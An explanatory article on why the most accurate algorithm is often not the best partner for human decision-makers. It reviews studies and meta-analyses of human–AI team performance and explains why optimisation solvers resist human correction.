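# Why optimal algorithms are often hard to combine with human judgement, and what is traded between machine and joint performance

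## What is the difference between the best algorithm and the best human–machine team?

Algorithms often assist people instead of replacing them. A pretrial officer in the United States sets bail after looking at a computed risk score, a doctor reads a scan alongside a model's diagnosis, and a manager hires with the results of a pre-employment assessment. Yet the people who build such systems tend to design and test them as though the output took effect directly. They look for the algorithm with the fewest errors or the lowest cost and call it optimal. In a number of settings, researchers have found that this algorithm is not the best one to give the officer, the doctor or the manager.

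Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in a hospital study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. They trained a model on 7,335 endoscope pictures of the eardrum to identify a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Thirteen clinicians then diagnosed 100 new pictures twice, first unaided and three months later with the model's diagnosis, which they were free to overrule. The model alone was right on 95% of the pictures, while three professors of otology averaged 78.7% unaided and 89.7% with the model.

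The professors made 300 readings between them. In 76 of these their unaided diagnosis had differed from the model's. They came round to the model's answer 50 times and were right in 48 of those, and they overruled it 26 times and were right in 11. Since the model was wrong on only five pictures, which makes 15 readings, at least 13 of the other 15 overrulings discarded a correct answer. So overruling roughly broke even. Most of the gap between 89.7% and 95% came from readings in which the professor had originally agreed with the model and now chose something else. Yi and colleagues put such changes down to the ordinary variation of a reader over time. (The study is small, and it left out every picture on which two specialists had disagreed, which probably flatters everybody's score.)

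The number to improve is the model's 95% if the hospital files the model's output as the diagnosis, but the team's 89.7% if a professor signs off every case. A change to the model that raises the first number does not necessarily raise the second. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, compare this with tennis, where the top-ranked player is not necessarily the best doubles partner.

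### Two scores for one algorithm

An algorithm f takes the information it has about a case and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. Its standalone performance, S(f), is the average result when that output takes effect without human involvement in the decision. Its joint performance, J(f), is the average result when a particular person works with f in a particular way. J therefore depends on the human response as well as the algorithm. The human response is the rule, fixed or learned, that the person uses to turn the output into a decision. J also depends on the way of working, meaning who sees what, in which order, and who makes the final decision.

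The closest formal treatment comes from McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. They handle a recommendation much as a medical statistician handles a prescription that the patient may or may not take. For an algorithm that always recommends something, their accounting comes to this:

J(f) = S(f) + the average change in the result when the person departs from the output

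The second term can be positive when a person knows something the algorithm does not, and it is negative when a person overrules good advice. McLaughlin and Spiess also treat the person's response as depending on the whole algorithm rather than on the single recommendation. A manager whose software recommends every applicant will read "hire" differently from one whose software recommends very few. A response that designers measured with the old algorithm may therefore not carry over to the new one.

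Now take all the algorithms that a designer could build. The standalone optimum, f_S, is the one with the highest S, and the joint optimum, f_J, is the one with the highest J for a given person and way of working. Two differences follow:

- joint gain = J(f_J) − J(f_S)
- standalone price = S(f_S) − S(f_J)

Neither can be negative, by definition. f_J has the highest J of any algorithm in the set, which includes f_S, so J(f_S) cannot exceed J(f_J). By the same argument, S(f_J) cannot exceed S(f_S). Measured values can still be negative if a designer wrongly predicts how people will respond, because the trained algorithm is then not the true f_J.

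McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online hiring game that shows how well the best algorithm and the best human–machine team each perform, at least among the few rules they tested. Each of 1,083 participants decided on 25 invented applicants, some good and some bad. The participant saw which role the applicant wanted, and the software saw only a personality type, A to E. Engineers were always good, while sales and communications applicants were a mixture. The best rule for the software alone is to hire every type except A, and it is right 76% of the time. A second rule also advises against type E. About three in five type-E applicants are good, so the second rule does worse on its own, at 72% when calculated from the published frequencies. But the good ones include engineers, whom participants tended to hire whatever the software recommended, and fewer than half of the other type-E applicants are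 good.

With people making the decisions, the first rule led to 76.2% correct choices and the second to 81.6%. The second rule was therefore 5.4 points better when used by people, although it was 4 points worse on its own. Participants also departed from the second rule more often (25.6% of the time against 19.7%), so the rule that produced better joint decisions had the lower adherence level, the share of recommendations that people carry out. The game's designers had the advantage of knowing exactly what participants could see and how it related to the correct answer, which few employers know about their managers.

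The gain from designing a machine for the team depends on the problem, and in theory it has no upper limit. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), which studies people who choose which cases to hand over to a machine, proves that in some families of problems the team's loss is unbounded if the machine is built without regard to that choice, but stays constant with the best machine for the team. Measured gains are more modest. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combines models that are each less accurate than a model trained for its own accuracy, and reports team accuracy up to 9% higher than with that model.

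### Ways of working

Everything so far has concerned advice, which is only one of the arrangements in use.

- In advice, the person sees the machine's answer and accepts or overrules it.
- In delegation, the person decides which cases to hand to the machine, ideally the kinds of case on which it makes the smaller errors.
- In deferral, the machine decides which cases to hand to the person. A common trigger is low confidence.
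- In steering a search, an optimiser works through a huge number of possible plans, such as timetables or delivery routes, while a person adds constraints, rules out some options or picks among candidates.
- In alternating control, person and machine take turns at the same task, as when a driver takes the wheel back from an autopilot. Each has to carry on from the situation that the other left.
- In checking finished work, the machine delivers something complete, such as a program or a proof, and the person approves, corrects or rejects it. A good deal then hangs on legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the work and check whether it is right.

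How human and machine are combined can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) kept the model and the eleven radiologists the same and changed only who advised whom. The task was to predict from plain MRI scans whether a brain tumour would show up brightly after an injection of contrast dye. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the feature, radiologists alone scored 0.698, radiologists advised by the model 0.743, and the model alone 0.824. When the model instead received the radiologist's prediction and confidence, the score was 0.841. The gain from 0.824 to 0.841 is small compared with its margin of error, but the difference between the two joint scores, 0.743 and 0.841, is not.

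*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, in which a person and a machine answer independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This did better than AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable the second person's time is. If J counts only correct answers, it leaves out effort, and it would also miss the time saved in the tumour study, where the model's help cut the radiologists' reading time from 45.6 to 30.6 seconds a case. Bansal and colleagues account for effort by lowering the team's score for each case the person has to solve. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that if better accuracy takes constant monitoring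 or long deliberation, the design may just have moved the burden onto the user.

### Augmentation, synergy and calibration

Most experiments on human–machine teams compare the team with its own members. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many researchers call complementarity, means that the team does better than the better of its two members. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment that produced both outcomes with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the team 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the team 90%, which is synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pooled 420 papers,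 found that the average result is closer to the hotel pattern, including for generative AI.

Synergy compares a team with its own members, whereas joint gain compares two algorithms used by the same person. The ear professors and their model had no synergy, but another model might have served them better. In the hiring game, people using the best standalone algorithm did about as well as the software alone (76.2% against 76%), and synergy appeared only when the algorithm was changed.

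Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses a stricter version of synergy, which compares the team, case by case, with whichever member did better on that case. A team that always chooses one of its members' two answers can at best match this benchmark, because the benchmark always uses the better answer. This standard seems too demanding for most practical purposes, since no hospital knows beforehand which answer is right. But it does show the most that a person could achieve by choosing perfectly between the two.

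Deciding when to rely on a machine is easier if the machine is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 diagnoses that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80 are right. But calibration alone does not make the confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence does not help a doctor decide which answers to check.

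### When the two optima coincide

If nobody intervenes, J(f) equals S(f) for every algorithm, so the two optima are the same. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, the best standalone algorithm is also the best adviser when a person follows every recommendation and the software has to make one in every case. This can fail if the software can withhold a recommendation in some cases, because a person with private information may do better on those cases than the software would. If the person ignores the software completely, every algorithm leads to the same result, so the joint gain is zero.

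A machine that is always right, and that people always follow, reaches the maximum on both scores. The second condition is easy to overlook. Berger and colleagues describe advice with four numbers: the person's accuracy p_H, the machine's accuracy p_AI, the share HR of correct contrary advice that the person takes, and the share FAR of wrong contrary advice that the person takes. They assume that the two err independently and that the person never abandons an answer on which both agree. Then

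J = p_H · p_AI + p_H · (1 − p_AI) · (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) · p_AI · HR

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly stands firm, and where the person rightly gives way. Since S is simply p_AI here, subtracting it gives

J − S = p_H · (1 − p_AI) · (1 − FAR) − (1 − p_H) · p_AI · (1 − HR)

The first part measures the machine's errors that the person catches, and the second measures the machine's correct answers that the person rejects. A perfect machine makes no errors, so only the second part remains, and J equals p_H + (1 − p_H) · HR. This is below 100% unless the person is already always right or always defers to the machine.

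In the ten datasets, people took correct contrary advice in only 34% of cases and resisted wrong contrary advice in 80%. With these rates, the formula predicts that a person who is right 80% of the time will be right 81.6% of the time when teamed with a machine that is 77% accurate, the average in the datasets, and 86.8% of the time when teamed with a flawless one. Improving the machine by 23 points therefore raises the team's accuracy by only about five. The example is somewhat pessimistic, because people would presumably trust a flawless machine more once they had learned to.

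Even with this kind of shortfall, the most accurate machine is still the best adviser, though it helps less than its accuracy suggests. This is because J in this formula never falls when p_AI rises and the rates of acceptance stay fixed. The most accurate machine and the best adviser differ when a change of algorithm affects something that the four averages leave out. The change may shift the machine's errors towards cases that the person handles well, as in the hiring game, or it may alter how the person responds.

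## How often does a human–machine team beat its better member?

Experiments tend to find that human–machine teams outperform the human alone but, on average, do not beat their better member, a pattern called augmentation without synergy. The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. Both report the average size of the difference between the team and its better member, not how many teams beat that member, and the experiments behind these averages vary enormously.

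### The 2026 meta-analysis

*AutoAnalysis*, which Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026, covers only generative AI, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Starting from 1,759 records that the researchers had collected in June, the agents followed citations in both directions until they had 15,495. They kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, then extracted 1,955 effect sizes, each for one comparison on one measure of performance. OpenAI models selected the papers and extracted the data, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but regard this as a sanity check.

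The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations (the typical distance of a score from the average), corrected slightly for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 then means people with AI average 75.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beats about 70% of people without it.

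That 0.53 is the actual figure for teams compared with people alone. Compared with the better member, teams did worse, with a g of −0.35, or 3.5 points lower in the same example. The second figure is based on far less evidence, because most researchers never measured how well the AI did by itself. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 of the 451 experiments, allow the comparison.

Results also varied much more between experiments than chance would explain. I², the estimated share of this variation that does not come from sampling error, was about 93% for both comparisons. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular team. Its confidence interval, −0.52 to −0.18, describes the uncertainty in the average, and many individual results lie outside it.

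Both averages may be somewhat too large. Excluding the eight experiments that fitted the overall pattern worst shrinks the shortfall against the better member from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

### The same pattern in older experiments

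In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured how well the person, the AI and the team each performed. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023, and most tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Team against person alone | g = 0.64 (370 effect sizes, 106 experiments) | g = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes, 451 experiments) |
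| Team against better member | g = −0.23 (370 effect sizes, 106 experiments) | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes, 54 experiments) |
| I² for the second comparison | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so each corroborates the other. They are not fully independent, because the same researchers used the same statistical model and the same definition of the better member in both. A flaw in the model or the definition would affect both results.

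The 2024 analysis also split the experiments by who was stronger alone. Where the person was stronger, the team beat both members (g = 0.46). Where the AI was stronger, the team did much better than the person (g = 0.74) but fell well short of the AI (g = −0.54). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial that is an extreme case of the second kind. Physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

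Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That may be right, but some of the split would appear even if they were not, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems and people tend to stick with their own answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, people accepted contrary advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong. At those rates, if the person is right 80% of the time and the machine 70%, the team is right 80% of the time, level with its better member. If the two accuracies are swapped, the team is right about 75% of the time, five points below its better member, even though the person is just as good at judging advice. This effect cannot produce the positive 0.46, so in those experiments people probably did choose well between their own answer and the machine's.

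The kind of task mattered too. Teams did worse than their better member when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did better on average when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though with only 34 effect sizes the true difference could be zero. A partial explanation from the 2026 analysis is that AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decisions, while the two were about level on creative work.

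### Dividing the work

Division of labour stands out among the ways of working that the 2026 analysis compared. Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031), presumably because each member can then do what it is better at. "More synergy" can mean a smaller loss, so the finding does not by itself show that such teams beat their better member.

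Vaccaro and colleagues rightly call these comparisons exploratory. They looked at one characteristic at a time, but characteristics overlap. For example, experiments that divide the work might also tend to recruit professionals, who gained more from AI than online crowdworkers did, and the analysis cannot separate the two influences. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons. Ten independent tests of characteristics that make no difference have about a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, and 0.031 is not far below that threshold.

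Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 data assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to tell us much. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval included zero (−0.42 to 0.87). The results for explanations are another reason to be cautious about such comparisons. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 data, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 data (p = 0.002).

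### Is the average too pessimistic?

One problem is that the baseline tends to be too high. Researchers do not know the true performance of the person or the machine, so they measure both and use the higher average, which is more likely to be the one raised by luck. Suppose both are truly right 75% of the time and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The higher measurement will then average 76.7%, so a team that is also right 75% of the time will appear, on average, 1.7 points worse than its better member.

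*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) describes this bias in general form and notes that researchers in several fields have rediscovered it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a short proof for scores drawn independently from one distribution. If F(x) is the chance that one score is at most x, the chance that the best of N scores is at most x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a typical one.

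The bias is probably too small to explain the results. It is largest when the two members are equally good, and with 50 people in each condition it would then be about 0.08 standard deviations, compared with measured shortfalls of 0.23 and 0.35. If one member is truly ten points better in the example above, the bias nearly disappears, because luck rarely changes which one scores higher. In a small experiment, the bias could still make a narrow success look like a failure.

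The choice of experiments may matter more. Researchers can measure the AI alone only on tasks it can finish alone, where it is likely to be strongest. Tasks that need both members have no standalone score to compare with, so they are left out of the calculation. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that the 54 experiments may differ systematically from the rest. This probably makes synergy look rarer than it is across all the work people do with AI. For jobs the AI can already do by itself, the 54 experiments are the right evidence, and on accuracy alone they would often support leaving the person out.

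Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when the machine is reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers.

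With this feedback, teams averaged slightly above their better member (g = 0.12), and without it slightly below (g = −0.17), but neither figure differs clearly from zero. The contrast is sharper where the AI explained its advice:

- With explanations and feedback, g was 0.30, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of −0.18 to 0.48.
- With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, with an interval of −0.48 to −0.11.

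Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn whether the explained advice was good. This is plausible, because a convincing reason for a wrong answer does harm if nobody learns that the answer was wrong.

The evidence is still thin, with only 24 effect sizes for the combination of explanations and feedback. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result held when the researchers controlled for each characteristic in the original analysis, one at a time. It is also unclear how much of the result carries over to ordinary work. A pretrial officer may wait months to learn whether a released defendant returns to court, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done.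 For such jobs, experiments without feedback may be more realistic.

### Stock control, where people added something

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that did beat its better member. In a classroom experiment, 69 people managed the stock of three fashion products in a computer game based on real sales data. In each period they decided how much to order, without knowing future demand or exactly when a delivery would arrive. A conventional optimisation program recommended an order size, and a language model could follow or override the recommendation. Each participant tried three ways of working, once each, randomly matched to the products.

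The score is profit as a share of an unattainable ideal, in which the shop serves every customer and never has anything left over.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimisation program alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the program | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the program | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

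People who had both kinds of advice and made the decision themselves earned about 10% more than the better of the person without the language model and the language model without the person. When people could only send the language model occasional guidance, the result was slightly worse than with no guidance. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change that.

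Participants contributed partly by noticing what the machines missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the program kept counting them as stock in transit and so recommended orders that were too small. The language model did not always detect this, and participants ordered more than it recommended. They also ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn.

Participants in the game read the language model's reasoning and saw actual demand after every period, so they had both the explanations and the feedback described in the reanalysis of learning. The result fits the idea that people need the two together, but it comes from one experiment, which did not vary either of them. The "person alone" in the comparison also had the optimisation program's advice, so the result shows what the language model and the person add to each other, without a comparison to a person who had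 no machine help.

### Does the average person gain, or only the average?

Human–machine teams can score higher on average than both the people alone and the machine alone, even if no team beats its better member. For example, if two people score 40 and 80 alone, they average 60, the same as a machine that scores 60. If the weaker person copies the machine and the stronger one ignores it, they score 60 and 80. The teams then average 70, ten points above both baselines, because only the stronger person ignored the machine. Yet neither team scores higher than its better member would alone.

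Baek and colleagues therefore distinguish population-level synergy, which compares averages, from individual-level synergy. The latter compares each person's team score with the higher of that person's own score and the machine's. The population-level gain in the stock game was 0.050. The average individual-level gain was 0.048 for the first product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for the third, and only the first was clearly different from zero. Their mean is about 0.02, so more than half of the apparent synergy disappears under the stricter comparison.

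Some people can gain from teaming up with the language model even if the average gain is near zero. No participant played the same product both with and without the model, so we can't directly identify who gained, but comparing the groups gives a minimum share. Suppose 70% of people would score 50 or less with their own better option, but only 30% of teams do. Then at least 40% of people would score above 50 only in a team. Baek and colleagues look for the score at which this gap is widest and conclude that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people gained on the three products.

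These minimums are less certain than they seem, because chance tends to inflate the widest of many gaps, just as it does the higher of two averages. The experiment had about 20 people for each combination of product and way of working. With two groups of that size, the widest gap would average roughly 17 percentage points even if the groups did not really differ. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 60%, but it could plausibly explain one of 30%.

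### A forecasting tournament, where people added nothing

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no gain from combining people and machines. They asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money in autumn 2025. The projects started after every language model's training data ended, and the forecasters finished before the results were in, so no model could have memorised the answers. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

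Nineteen language models compared every possible pair of 30 projects. Together, 346 managers covered the same pairs, judging three each, and the researchers pooled their choices into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without digital help. The researchers scored each predicted ranking by its correlation with the actual one, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the managers 0.19 and the weakest investor 0.04. Averaging the best model with the best investor gave 0.67, lower than the model alone.

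With only 30 projects, the difference between 0.74 and 0.67 could probably be due to chance. The researchers also chose the best model after seeing the results, which inflates its score, although the combination includes the same model and so benefits too. In a second round with 26 other projects and no human forecasters, Gemini 2.5 Pro was again among the strongest models, but correlations were slightly lower overall.

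Because the model was so much better than the investor, equal weights may have held the team back. But the published figures imply that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. If that is right, even the best possible weights would lift the team's result less than 0.01 above the model's 0.74, because the model's ranking already contained nearly everything useful in the investor's.

Which person counts as the best partner also depends on the measure. The managers ranked the whole list badly, but their top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Someone looking for a few big successes would have done better to ask the managers.

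The tournament only tested combining forecasts after they had been made. The investors never saw a model's reasoning, could not argue with it and had no earlier results to learn from. Csaszar and colleagues leave open whether people and models would do better if they worked on the forecast together.

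## Why do many optimal algorithms leave no room for human input?

The investors in the Kickstarter tournament had no influence on the models' forecasts, and users of optimisation programs are often in a similar position. These programs take an objective, such as the lowest total cost, and constraints, such as the number of buses available, and search for the plan that scores best. The user supplies information at the start and receives a plan at the end. If part of the plan turns out to be wrong, correcting it by hand can be surprisingly expensive.

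### A four-item example

The knapsack problem asks which items to pack, within a weight limit, to get the most value. Suppose the limit is 10.

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

The best choice is B and C, worth 14. The user then learns that B is unavailable. If the user keeps C, A is too heavy to add, so the user adds D instead, for a total of 11. Solving the problem again gives A and D, worth 13, so one piece of human knowledge has changed the decision on every item.

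The plan A and D scores 7% below the original optimum and shares nothing with it. It is a near-optimal alternative, which is a plan that scores almost as well as the best one but may differ from it greatly.

### Knowledge that arrives after the run

Most optimisers need the whole objective before they start, but people often find out what they want only when they see a result. In 2017, Boston's public schools used an algorithm to choose new start times. According to Sleep Review, the plan followed 18 months of feedback from 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff, and would have raised the share of secondary pupils starting at 8:00 or later from 27% to over 94%. But The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes how some parents of younger children learned that school would begin at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Some families faced three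 different bus schedules. The district shelved the plan two weeks after the school committee unanimously approved it.

The district had consulted people, but before there was a timetable for them to react to. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a paper on drawing school attendance zones, likewise reports that people struggle to state their preferences before they see feasible zones.

Bayesian optimisation has a milder form of the problem. Scientists use it to choose the next experiment when experiments are expensive. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far and proposes a promising candidate. An expert's knowledge can go into the model's structure, its prior assumptions or the starting points. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) calls building in knowledge this way extremely challenging in practice and suggests that it is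 often reasonable to let the expert intervene during the run, for instance by choosing among several proposed experiments.

### One answer out of many

A solver usually returns a single plan, even when others are just as good. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two quantities, of which the model maximises only the first. The feasible plans fill a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100). Every plan on the edge between the last two corners scores 100, so the solver picks one arbitrarily, and the second quantity could be anything from 1 to 100. A user who cares about the second quantity but left it out of the model gets a high or low value by chance.

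If the third corner moves slightly, to (99, 100), the only optimum is (100, 1). A user willing to accept 1% less on the first quantity could have 100 times as much of the second, but would not learn this from the optimum alone. Viens and colleagues point out that commercial solvers can already produce pools of alternative solutions, so this limitation depends partly on how the solver is configured.

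### Parts that depend on each other

Boston's timetable was also hard to adjust one school at a time. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* that districts stagger start times so that a bus can serve one school and then another. Changing one school's start time can therefore leave another school without a bus. The Boston plan changed the times at 105 of 125 schools, and granting one head teacher a small exception could have affected other schools.

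In the worst case, the disruption grows with the size of the problem. Kumabe and Yoshida (2024) prove this in *Average sensitivity of the Knapsack Problem*, using two kinds of item and a knapsack that holds a total weight of 1. Suppose there are 100 of each kind. Each large item weighs 0.01 and is worth 0.01, so all 100 fit exactly. Each small item weighs 0.0001 and is worth 0.000001. If one large item becomes unavailable, all 100 small items fit in the space it leaves. The optimal solution therefore changes by 101 items, although adding the 100 small ones raises the total value by only about 0.01%.

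Kumabe and Yoshida also show that an algorithm can avoid such large changes if it is allowed to fall short of the best value by a small fraction ε. The number of items that change in its answer when one item is removed, averaged over all the items that could be removed, then has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the list. This limit is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so allowing a larger loss of value makes a more stable answer possible.

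### Inside the search

Interrupting a solver halfway would not help most users, because the intermediate results rarely look like plans. Many solvers use branch and bound, which first solves an easier version of the problem in which items can be split. The value of that solution is an upper limit on the value of any packing that keeps items whole.

In the four-item example, the solver's first answer is all of A and four-fifths of B, worth 14.6. B can't be split, so this isn't a usable packing, and the final answer doesn't include A. The solver then divides the packings into those with B and those without. If it starts with the packings that include B, it finds B and C, worth 14. The ceiling for the other group is again 14.6, but all the values are whole numbers, so no packing without B can be worth more than 14, and the solver discards that whole group without checking its packings individually.

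That group contains A and D, the plan the user will need if B is unavailable. Discarding groups makes the method fast, and it is harmless if the user only ever wants the best score. But users change their minds, and they can't go back to a plan that the solver never constructed. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a chat interface for problems with several objectives, cites experiments from the 1990s in which people went back to alternatives they had rejected.

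### Too fast to interrupt

Some algorithms act before anyone could respond. Software that matches drivers with passengers in a ride-hailing service makes too many decisions for a person to review each one. People still influence the result, but in advance. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) note in *Let's Have a Conversation* that even in such largely automated systems, teams must first work out what to optimise.

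An algorithm's speed excludes people only when its decision has to take effect immediately. If a timetable takes a second to compute, people can still spend a month reviewing it before it is approved. In planning problems, slow solvers are a more common obstacle to human input than fast ones, because each correction requires another long run.

### What an optimality guarantee covers

A proof of optimality shows that no other plan in the model scores better on the model's objective. It does not cover anything the model leaves out or gets wrong. *ORACLE* (2025), which proposes a method for designing energy systems, even says we can be confident that the cheapest design in the model is not the cheapest in real life.

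Suppose the model's value for each plan may be off by up to δ. The plan that looks best can then be up to 2δ worse than the true best, because the model may overrate the first by δ and underrate the second by δ. If each total in the knapsack example could be off by one point, the true totals might be 14 for A and D and only 13 for B and C. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power* (2025) observes that many alternatives may differ from the optimum by much less than the uncertainty in the problem. In such cases, a person who chooses the plan ranked second may lose nothing by doing so.

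A human change can therefore lower the computed score and still improve the outcome. Suppose the user tells the solver to exclude B, and the score drops from 14 to 13. If B is unavailable, the original plan would have delivered only C, worth 7, so the change gains 6 points by correcting an error in the problem statement. The change also corrects an error if B is available but has a serious drawback that its value of 7 leaves out. If the user is mistaken about B, the change loses a point.

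In all these cases, the solver receives the same instruction and the score drops by the same amount, so the user cannot tell repairs from mistakes by the score alone. Anyone who judges human overrides only by the model's objective will count every repair as a loss. The score does show the size of the drop, so the user can consider whether the reason for excluding B is worth one point.

### How practitioners revise their models

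Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, studied how this works in practice by interviewing 15 people in the United States who build optimisation models in fields including logistics, healthcare, education and defence. Six were PhD students, but everyone had completed at least one real-world project. In interviews averaging 44 minutes, participants described one or two past projects and drew a diagram of the steps.

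The researchers identified six stages: finding out what the problem is, preparing data, formulating the model, programming it, checking it and putting it into use. Participants moved back and forth between these stages. Clients' first descriptions of the problem tended to be vague and sometimes contradictory, and developers often discovered what was missing by showing people a proposed solution. One analyst with more than a decade of experience said that customers found something missing from the model "99% of the time", often a rule they had never mentioned. That figure is one person's impression, but other participants described the same cycle of proposal, criticism and revision.

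Long running times made the cycle harder. One participant recalled a model that took 48 hours to solve. Another participant's model took over 24 hours, so the team broke the problem into stages and used heuristics, which are quick methods that don't guarantee an optimal solution. The team in effect gave up that guarantee to get a model it could use and revise. The developers didn't always understand the solver either. One compared it to a black box, and another could only adjust its settings and see what happened.

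The study can't show how common these experiences are, because the sample is small and nine participants came through personal contacts or other participants. Lawless and colleagues also did not interview the clients, who might have said the developers asked the wrong questions.

### Is the algorithm really the obstacle?

The developers in these interviews managed to add the missing rules. Exact solvers generally accept new constraints easily. Excluding B takes one extra line, and the solver then returns A and D with the same guarantee as before. *LAPPI* (2025) describes interactive optimisation as a loop in which the system revises weights or constraints after the user's feedback and solves again. On this view, people are shut out when only specialists can operate the interface or when nobody revisits the problem statement. Ackoff (1979) made a similar complaint in *The Future of Operational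 Research is Past*, arguing that the field needed to rethink its idea of optimisation and how it practised and taught its methods.

San Francisco's new school start times offer some evidence for this. Two of the researchers behind the Boston algorithm, Delarue and Martin, worked with the city on them. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, they used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the solving time from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. Officials could select constraints in a spreadsheet and see the best timetables that met them. The city changed the times at all 133 schools in 2021, and *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the change saves more than $5 million a year.

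The researchers conclude that better interactive tools are a wiser investment than faster algorithms, although their own tool depended on a fast algorithm. The comparison with Boston also doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because San Francisco had to comply with a new state law and its schools were teaching online when the planning began, which probably made change easier to accept.

Drossman and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a simplified version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. Language models played 436 parents, principals and officials, each with hidden preferences, and another language model operated the solver for them. The simulated users reached a schedule that was best for them in 65% of conversations, compared with 17% after a single exchange. Even when they tried to state everything at the outset, the figure was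 only 26%.

These results probably overstate what real users would gain. The simulated users could check whether a schedule was the best possible for them, which no parent can do, and their preferences never changed. The researchers also counted the best schedule found at any point, which favours longer conversations.

The interface also mattered. The 65% success rate came from a version that could change the model only through four fixed operations, such as setting a school's start time or capping the disruption. A version that wrote its own code succeeded 55% of the time. In one conversation it suggested leaving some schools without any start time, and the simulated principal agreed, unable to see that this broke the model.

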